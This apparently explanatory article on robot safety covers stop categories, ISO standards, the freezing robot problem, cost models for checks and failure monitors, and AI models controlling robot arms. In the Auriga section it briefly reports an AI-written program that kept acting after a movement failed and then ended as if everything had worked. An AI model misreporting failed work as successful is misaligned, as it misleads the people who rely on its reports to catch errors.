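| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then lose power | The arm can stop gently, but the gripper must hold without power |
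| 2 | The motors brake the arm and keep their power | The arm and gripper can hold the glass level |

A category 2 stop is the least likely to disturb the glass, but it depends on working motors and controls. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore includes monitored standstill, a safety function that checks that a powered robot isn't moving. Category 0 suits a robot whose control system can no longer be trusted, because that failure is a bigger problem than spilled water.

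If a robot arm has pinned a person's hand against a table, stopping the arm does not relieve the pressure, and locked brakes may hold the hand there until someone releases the brakes. The arm should back away, but moving in the wrong direction would crush the hand harder. Designers have to work out this response in advance, because the hand would stay trapped during the two seconds a planner might need to choose a direction.

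A robot that helps someone out of a chair can't just stop or let go, since the person may be half standing with their weight on the robot's arm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 excludes equipment for lifting or transporting people.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

The problem is worse for a robot on two legs, because cutting its power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Even with power, it has to keep making small movements to stay upright. A category 1 stop would work only if the robot first sat down or reached some other stable position, which takes time and may need free floor space.

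The existing standards leave a gap here. BSI, the British standards body, notes in its account of a proposed new standard that ISO's standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025), a page from Serbia's standards institute, lists it as a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, which ISO describes as under review. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A separate second part, on installing such robots for particular jobs, is due to follow. Both parts concern industrial robots, and the draft of Part 1 excludes other settings, so the finished standard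 would not cover a humanoid that serves water in a home.

### Movements that a person does not expect

People near a robot plan their own movements around what they expect it to do. Suppose the robot is about to set the glass down on the right side of the table, and the seated person reaches for a phone on the left. If the robot then switches to a spot on the left that is better for the glass, its arm will move toward the person's hand, creating a danger that the old plan didn't have.

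The experiment by Tusseyeva and colleagues gives some evidence that people notice such changes. Participants tried four versions of the arm, two of which also slowed down when the person's heart rate rose. They ranked the versions from safest to least safe, giving the plain fixed path an average rank of 2.15 and the plain replanned path 2.77, a statistically significant difference. The plain replanned path saved the most time but felt the least safe. Heart rates and the questionnaires after each trial showed no significant difference between the two plain versions. The replanning arm also moved faster at times, so the study can't separate the effect of unpredictable motion from that of speed.

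Slowing the arm in response to a rising heart rate didn't help. On the fixed path, it made participants feel slightly less safe, possibly because the arm stopped more often.

An unexpected robot movement can also make a person move dangerously. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) had 29 people solve a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. At some point the arm approached in a straight line and stopped 0 to 25 cm from the tablet. Its speed was 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two observers then searched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as jerking shoulders or a sudden head movement.

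Kirschner and colleagues used the results to limit the arm's speed according to its distance from the person. In a test with eleven people, the limit prevented involuntary movements in five of six cases. Six cases are too few to tell how often the limit would fail in daily use. A startled person could knock the glass out of the gripper or jerk a hand into the arm faster than the 1.6 m/s that the distance formula usually assumes.

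A robot that has to change its plan near someone can reduce these risks by slowing down before it changes direction. It can also choose a new path close to the old one, even if another would be slightly better for the task. Both take longer, but they give the person a chance to notice the change.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that tries to avoid every possible collision may stop moving. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot side by side, with their centres two metres apart. Each takes up a circle with a radius of 30 cm, and the robot's uncertainty about where they will be adds 30 cm to that radius for every second it looks ahead. After *t* seconds, the apparently safe gap between them is 1.4 − 0.6*t* metres wide. A robot that needs 80 cm can therefore plan to pass between them only within the next second. If it needs longer to reach them, it will treat that path as blocked,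 and it may stop because it treats every other path as blocked too.

Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that predicting people's movements more accurately doesn't solve it, because a dense crowd may have no gap even if the robot correctly predicts where each person would walk on their own. People still get through such crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed a planner that predicts the movements of the robot and the people together, so it can find a path that opens up when someone steps aside.

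One planner that relies on people making room for the robot was tested on recordings of pedestrians outside a building, where its paths were about as good as those of the real pedestrians. But recorded people can't react to a robot, so the test doesn't show that people would make room for one. Someone looking at a phone may not notice the robot, and a person seated at a table can't easily step aside. If the robot relies on people to move and they don't, it may hit them.

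The protective-distance formula assumes the opposite, that the person walks straight at the robot. A safety function based on it will stop the robot whatever the planner predicts, so modelling cooperation can't remove every freeze, but it can help the planner choose routes and speeds that rarely trigger a stop. With the full glass, for example, the robot could approach slowly from the side where the person can see it, wait outside the protective distance, and come closer at a speed within the force limits once the person has moved their hands away.

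## When caution saves more than it costs

A check, a pause or a slower movement takes time on every attempt, but it helps only on the attempts that would otherwise have gone wrong. Whether it is worth the time depends on how often errors happen, how many of them it prevents, how often it delays the robot unnecessarily, and how serious the errors are.

### The cost of one check

Suppose the robot is about to set the full glass on the table. The glass tips over 5% of the time, for instance because it lands on the edge of a magazine. A camera check takes 2 seconds, predicts 80% of these spills and wrongly blocks 3% of good placements. After a block, the robot spends 20 seconds finding a better spot, and the second attempt always works. If the glass tips over, mopping up and fetching more water takes 300 seconds. All these numbers are illustrative.

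| Average cost per placement | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| The check itself | 0 s | 2 s |
| Correct blocks | 0 s | 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.80 s |
| Wrong blocks | 0 s | 0.95 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.57 s |
| Errors | 0.05 × 300 = 15 s | 0.05 × 0.2 × 300 = 3 s |
| Total | 15 s | 6.37 s |

If the robot is carrying an empty plastic cup instead, an error loses only the 10 seconds it takes to pick the cup up again. The average time lost is then 0.5 seconds without the check and 3.47 seconds with it, so the robot should put the cup down without checking.

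The check and the blocks together take 3.37 seconds on average, whatever an error costs. In return, the check prevents an error in 4% of placements (80% of 5%). It therefore pays if 4% of the cost of an error is more than 3.37 seconds, which means that an error has to cost more than about 84 seconds. This threshold moves a lot when one of the assumptions changes:

| Change | The check pays if an error costs more than |
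|---|---|
| None | 84 s |
| Errors happen 1% of the time | 344 s |
| Errors happen 20% of the time | 36 s |
| The check detects only half of the errors | 123 s |
| The check wrongly blocks 10% of good placements | 118 s |
| The check takes no extra time | 34 s |

The last row applies if the robot can check the table while it is still driving to it. The first change is less welcome for designers because the same check becomes harder to justify as a robot gets better at a task. The calculation also assumes that the situation doesn't get worse during the check, which would be false if the glass were already slipping.

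Injuries don't fit into this calculation. To include them, a designer would have to decide how many seconds of saved time are worth one scald, and the result would depend almost entirely on that number. The calculation could also favor a robot that injures someone if it saved enough time on other days, even if the injured person gained nothing from that. Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, but they use it to decide how much to spend on safety, such as on improving roads, whereas a robot would use it to decide how much danger to impose on the person at the table. It makes more sense to limit the danger first, as separation monitoring does, and then compare costs only among the actions that stay within the limit.

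### Waiting for information

Sometimes the robot can't check a fact yet but will learn it by waiting. Economists have studied the value of waiting in decisions about land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if it stays intact. If it's left intact, people can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. Comparing the expected benefits of the two options as if the choice were final today therefore makes development look better than it is. Claude Henry (1974) found something similar in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

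Suppose the robot has reached the table and the seated person is holding a folded newspaper. There is a 10% chance that they are about to spread it out and knock over a glass placed on the nearest free spot, which would again delay the robot by 300 seconds. If the robot waits 8 seconds, it will see what they do. If they spread out the newspaper, the robot needs another 15 seconds to use a different spot.

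| Situation | Act now | Wait 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Full glass, and the robot learns what the person will do | 30 s | 9.5 s |
| Cup with a tight lid, which takes 20 s to pick up again | 2 s | 9.5 s |
| Full glass, but the robot learns nothing | 30 s | 38 s |
| Full glass, and half the time the robot loses its chance to put it down and needs another 60 s | 30 s | 39.5 s |

With the lidded cup, acting now is better because the mistake is easy to undo. In the third row, the robot loses 8 seconds by waiting and then faces the same risk as before. In the fourth, the robot learns something useful, but the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of the information. If the opportunity is certain to pass during the wait, waiting amounts to deciding not to act, as in the earlier example of the traveller's train.

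Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it provides is imperfect. In the first row, it only needs to reveal 29% of the cases in which the person would knock over the glass.

The argument for waiting holds only if the information will arrive while the robot does nothing. A person may learn what they need from the next day's newspaper, but a robot won't find out whether a table wobbles by waiting. It needs a touch test like the one described earlier.

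### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did a similar calculation for runtime monitors. Their cost model covers the simplest response to an alarm, which is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again.

The model's unit is one reset. Each step of the robot counts as *c*, set so that a successful attempt of median length totals 0.1. A failed attempt also ends in a reset, followed by a new attempt. The table shows the inputs for a monitor that measures how long the robot's hand has gone without progress. They come from the two main settings, in which OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 attempted altered tabletop tasks in simulation.

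| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of attempts that fail | 0.1372 | 0.1143 |
| *d* | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| *T* | Length of a failed attempt, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| *t* | Average step of the alarm in a failure | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| *s* | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| *S* | Average length those successes would have had | 116.00 | 128.87 |
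| *c* | Cost of one step | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
| *C* | Average cost of completing a task with no monitor | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |

A correct alarm saves only the steps between the alarm and the timeout, because the attempt ends in a reset either way. For OpenVLA-OFT, this saving is *c*(*T* − *t*) = 87 × 0.1/97, or about 0.09 resets.

A false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. The robot then has to reset and complete the task from the beginning, although it skips the rest of the interrupted attempt. The net loss is 1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *s*) = 1 + 0.2972 − 0.0558, or about 1.24 resets.

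The monitor breaks even if the savings from correct alarms equal the cost of false ones. With *f*\* as the share of successful attempts that get a false alarm at this point, the condition is

*p* × *d* × *c*(*T* − *t*) = (1 − *p*) × *f*\* × [1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *s*)]

Solving for *f*\* gives

*f*\* = *p* *d* *c*(*T* − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)[1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *s*)])

With the numbers for OpenVLA-OFT, this is

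*f*\* = (0.1372 × 0.879 × 0.0897) / (0.8628 × 1.2414) = 0.0101

The monitor therefore does more harm than good if it raises false alarms in more than 1.01% of successful attempts. This limit is low because a false alarm does about 14 times as much harm as a correct alarm does good, and successes are about six times as common as failures. For π0.5, the same formula gives a limit of 0.45%.

The actual false-alarm rates were 7.25% and 7.04%. With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on the alarms added 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), an increase of 28% over never intervening.

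A better detector would not solve the problem by itself. Even an ideal one that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set the alarm threshold for false alarms in 5% of successes, a common target in the field, so the monitor would have lost more than it saved even if it had met that target exactly.

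The other monitors did not do much better. The table shows how much each one added to the cost of a completed task.

| What triggers the alarm | Policy | Added cost, in resets |
|---|---|---|
| No progress by the hand | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0835 |
| Jerky commands | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0563 |
| Jerky commands | π0.5 | 0.0698 |
| The policy's internal activity | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4988 |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | π0.5 | 0.0235 |
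| Reaching step 168 | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0038 |

The last row shows a clock that stops every attempt at the same step and uses no sensors. It had the smallest net loss, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The monitor based on internal activity did worst because its false-alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to 26.5% on new attempts. The monitor based on disagreement had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3% but still produced a net loss.

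In both main settings, no monitor demonstrably lowered cost compared with never intervening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also chose each threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms, but in five of eight cases the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test attempts. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the added cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, but still no monitor was clearly worthwhile.

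These results cast doubt on how researchers usually select monitors. The real monitors did better on the standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but they did not beat never intervening on cost in any of 15 comparisons.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Results were better where failures were common. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested the monitor of internal activity in six evaluations with the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. In three of them, the monitor led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed.

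More failures don't always make a detector more useful, though. With stronger disturbances, 87 of 150 attempts failed, and even an ideal detector had to keep its false-alarm rate below about 10% to be worth using. A new attempt was likely to fail too, so throwing away a success did a lot of harm. The monitor that counts steps without progress had a false-alarm rate of 9.68% there and added 0.26 resets per task.

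The more important limitation for a robot with a glass of water is that the model counts only resets and time, not damage. Suppose every failure of OpenVLA-OFT also caused damage equivalent to *D* resets, and every correct alarm prevented it. The saving from a correct alarm would rise from 0.09 to 0.09 + *D*. The loss from a false alarm would also rise slightly, because the replacement attempt might cause damage. With its false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the monitor would break even at *D* ≈ 0.6, or about 36 seconds of mopping if a reset takes one minute. If only half of the correct alarms came early enough to prevent the damage, *D* would have to be about 1.3 to break even.

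So a monitor that is useless for a robot stacking plastic blocks could be worth having for one that carries water, even with the same error rates. But it has to detect a coming spill early enough for the robot to prevent it. Checking whether the hand has stopped moving is a good way to tell that the robot is stuck, but it does little to predict that a glass is about to tip. Stopping must also be safe, since a false alarm that spills the water does far more harm than one that only forces a reset.

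Valuing the robot's time more highly has a smaller effect. If the robot's time on a typical successful attempt is worth half a reset instead of a tenth, the monitor is worth using with OpenVLA-OFT only if its false alarm rate is below about 4%, and the actual rate is still higher than that.

### Slowing down only when the risk rises

A robot can avoid some of these drawbacks by slowing down instead of stopping. Shangguan and colleagues tried this with the physical robot arm that carries objects on a tray. Their software slows the joints as the estimated risk of a fall rises. The speed decreases linearly from full speed at a risk of 0 to the minimum speed at 0.5, the level that marks the last useful moment for an emergency stop.

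One reported movement was planned to take 1.2 seconds, but at full speed the object fell after about 0.86 seconds. When the speed control slowed the arm selectively based on risk, the arm finished successfully in 1.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds longer than planned. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds, or at least 0.6 seconds longer than planned.

These differences matter in a factory that repeats the movement all day. When a fall causes a 300-second delay, an extra 0.1 seconds per movement is worthwhile if it prevents more than one fall in 3,000 movements. An extra 0.6 seconds has to prevent more than one in 500. Uniform slowness also adds the same delay to every movement, while selective control adds almost no time when the risk stays low.

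But uniform slowness doesn't depend on a monitor. Selective control saves 0.5 seconds per movement, and one additional fall in 600 movements would cancel that saving. In the tests on the physical robot, the most precise version of the network missed 1.5% of failures. If one movement in ten would fail at full speed, the missed failures alone would cause a fall about once in 670 movements, and late alarms would add more. With more serious accidents, uniform slowness is the better option. The comparison also uses only one example of a very fast movement, so it shows that selective slowness can work but not how much time it usually saves.

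For the glass, the robot can combine the two. It can always move slowly where a monitor would have no time to react, such as above the table, and adjust its speed to the estimated risk on the open floor.

### Time spent reasoning and time spent moving

Another form of caution is to think longer before each movement. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studies robots controlled directly by a general-purpose AI model. The paper's system, AMP1, gives the model camera images and lets it write short programs that move the arm. After each movement, the model uses the result to choose its next action.

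Researchers tested AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 in 108 trials on physical robot arms and compared it with two policies trained on robot data, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. AMP1 succeeded in 104 trials, FLUX in 49 and π0.5 in 30. But successful trials took AMP1 280 seconds on average, compared with 44 for FLUX and 62 for π0.5. AMP1's robot moved for only 69 of those 280 seconds, while the model spent the other 211 (75%) reasoning.

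| Task | AMP1, moving | AMP1, reasoning | AMP1, successes | FLUX, total time | FLUX, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube beside a bowl | 22 s | 72 s | 9 of 9 | 20 s | 9 of 9 |
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 44 s | 138 s | 9 of 9 | 30 s | 9 of 9 |
| Pour cubes onto a plate | 39 s | 196 s | 7 of 9 | 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 74 s | 410 s | 7 of 9 | – | 0 of 9 |

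On the first two tasks, the reasoning did not make the robot more reliable and made it five to six times slower. On the last task, the bowl lay upside down and was too wide to grip, so a robot could succeed only by working out another method.

The better choice overall depends on how serious a failure is. FLUX failed about 1.2 times for every success and AMP1 about 0.04 times. If the robot can keep trying until it succeeds, the extra 236 seconds that AMP1 needs are worthwhile when each failed attempt wastes more than about 200 seconds, including cleanup. This estimate is rough because the average times cover different mixes of tasks. It also favors FLUX, which never succeeded on four of the twelve tasks, so retrying would not have helped there. However, AMP1 could continue after a collision interrupted the arm, while such an error ended the trial for the other two. AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials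 without this advantage, which would put the threshold at roughly 220 seconds.

Long reasoning works best when the scene stays still. Bagherieh and colleagues point out that the model can't reconsider a movement while the arm is carrying it out, so a slipping object may need a response before the model's next turn. All four of AMP1's failures would be hard for a robot to undo. In two trials, cubes fell outside the plate during pouring, and in the other two, a bowl rolled off the table. Thinking between movements could not have stopped the cubes in mid-air, and it could not stop falling water either.

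Some of the reasoning is repeated work. In simulation, Bagherieh and colleagues let the system practise and keep notes and programs from earlier attempts. After two rounds of practice, it needed about half as many model calls. However, each practice attempt started with a fresh scene, which is easy to set up in a simulator but much harder in a kitchen, where practice can break glasses.

### When recovery uses up the task's allowance

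A robot that keeps correcting its mistakes can also run out of time. *Auriga Technical Report* describes this in detail for a system in which the AI model GPT-6 Astra controls simulated robots. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, each task has a limit of 200 to 1,900 movement steps. The simulation pauses while the model reasons, so reasoning doesn't count towards the limit.

| Average per attempt | 3,405 successes | 2,894 failures |
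|---|---|---|
| Share of the step limit used | 65.6% | 96.4% |
| Model calls | 30.3 | 67.6 |
| Total time | 11.5 min | 27.5 min |

These averages don't prove that recovery caused the failures, since success ends an attempt early and harder tasks take longer anyway. Individual cases show how recovery can cause a failure. In one, the robot had 800 steps to stack three bowls. It recovered from an early slip and had two bowls stacked after 242 steps, but then placed the third at an angle. When it tried to level that bowl at step 440, it lifted the whole stack, which slipped and rolled onto its side. Its attempts to push the bowls upright failed, and it ran out of steps with a score of 15 out of 100.

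In another case, a robot in a simulated kitchen had to put bread and a kebab in a toaster oven within 100 requests to the model. At request 41, the bread slipped and landed under the wire rack. To reach it, the robot had to pull out the rack, but the rack's thin rail kept slipping from the gripper between requests 63 and 86. By the time the rack moved, 14 requests remained, too few to lift the bread onto it.

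Levelling the third bowl put finished work at risk, so the robot should have treated it as a new risky action, with its own check. In the kitchen, by contrast, the first mistake created a second task harder than the original. A robot that has spilled water faces the same problem if it has to move a chair to reach the puddle.

Adding more checks does not reliably help. In a test with 50 attempts per version, Auriga succeeded in 42 when the model chose where to pause and look. When the software also paused after every gripper action that a later movement depended on, Auriga paused about 14 times per attempt and succeeded in 37. The difference of five could be chance, but there was no sign that the extra pauses helped. Removing the preview, which shows the model a whole movement before the robot makes it, reduced successes to 36.

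Some checks even save time. Auriga's model can write programs that move the robot, and it normally reviews each planned movement and gets a report afterwards. With these checks, it succeeded in all 30 attempts of another test and needed 46 model calls per attempt. When the programs could move the robot without a review or a report, it succeeded in 20 and needed 72 calls per attempt. One program took eight more actions after a movement had gone wrong and then ended as if everything had worked.

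A preview can also show whether a correction fits in the remaining time. In one attempt at swapping two T-shaped blocks, the model detected at step 345 that a block was turned 94 degrees the wrong way, with 55 steps left. Its first correction would have taken 95 steps and its second 57. The preview showed this before the robot moved, so the model could discard both plans and combine the movements into a 51-step sequence. The robot finished at step 396, four steps before the limit.
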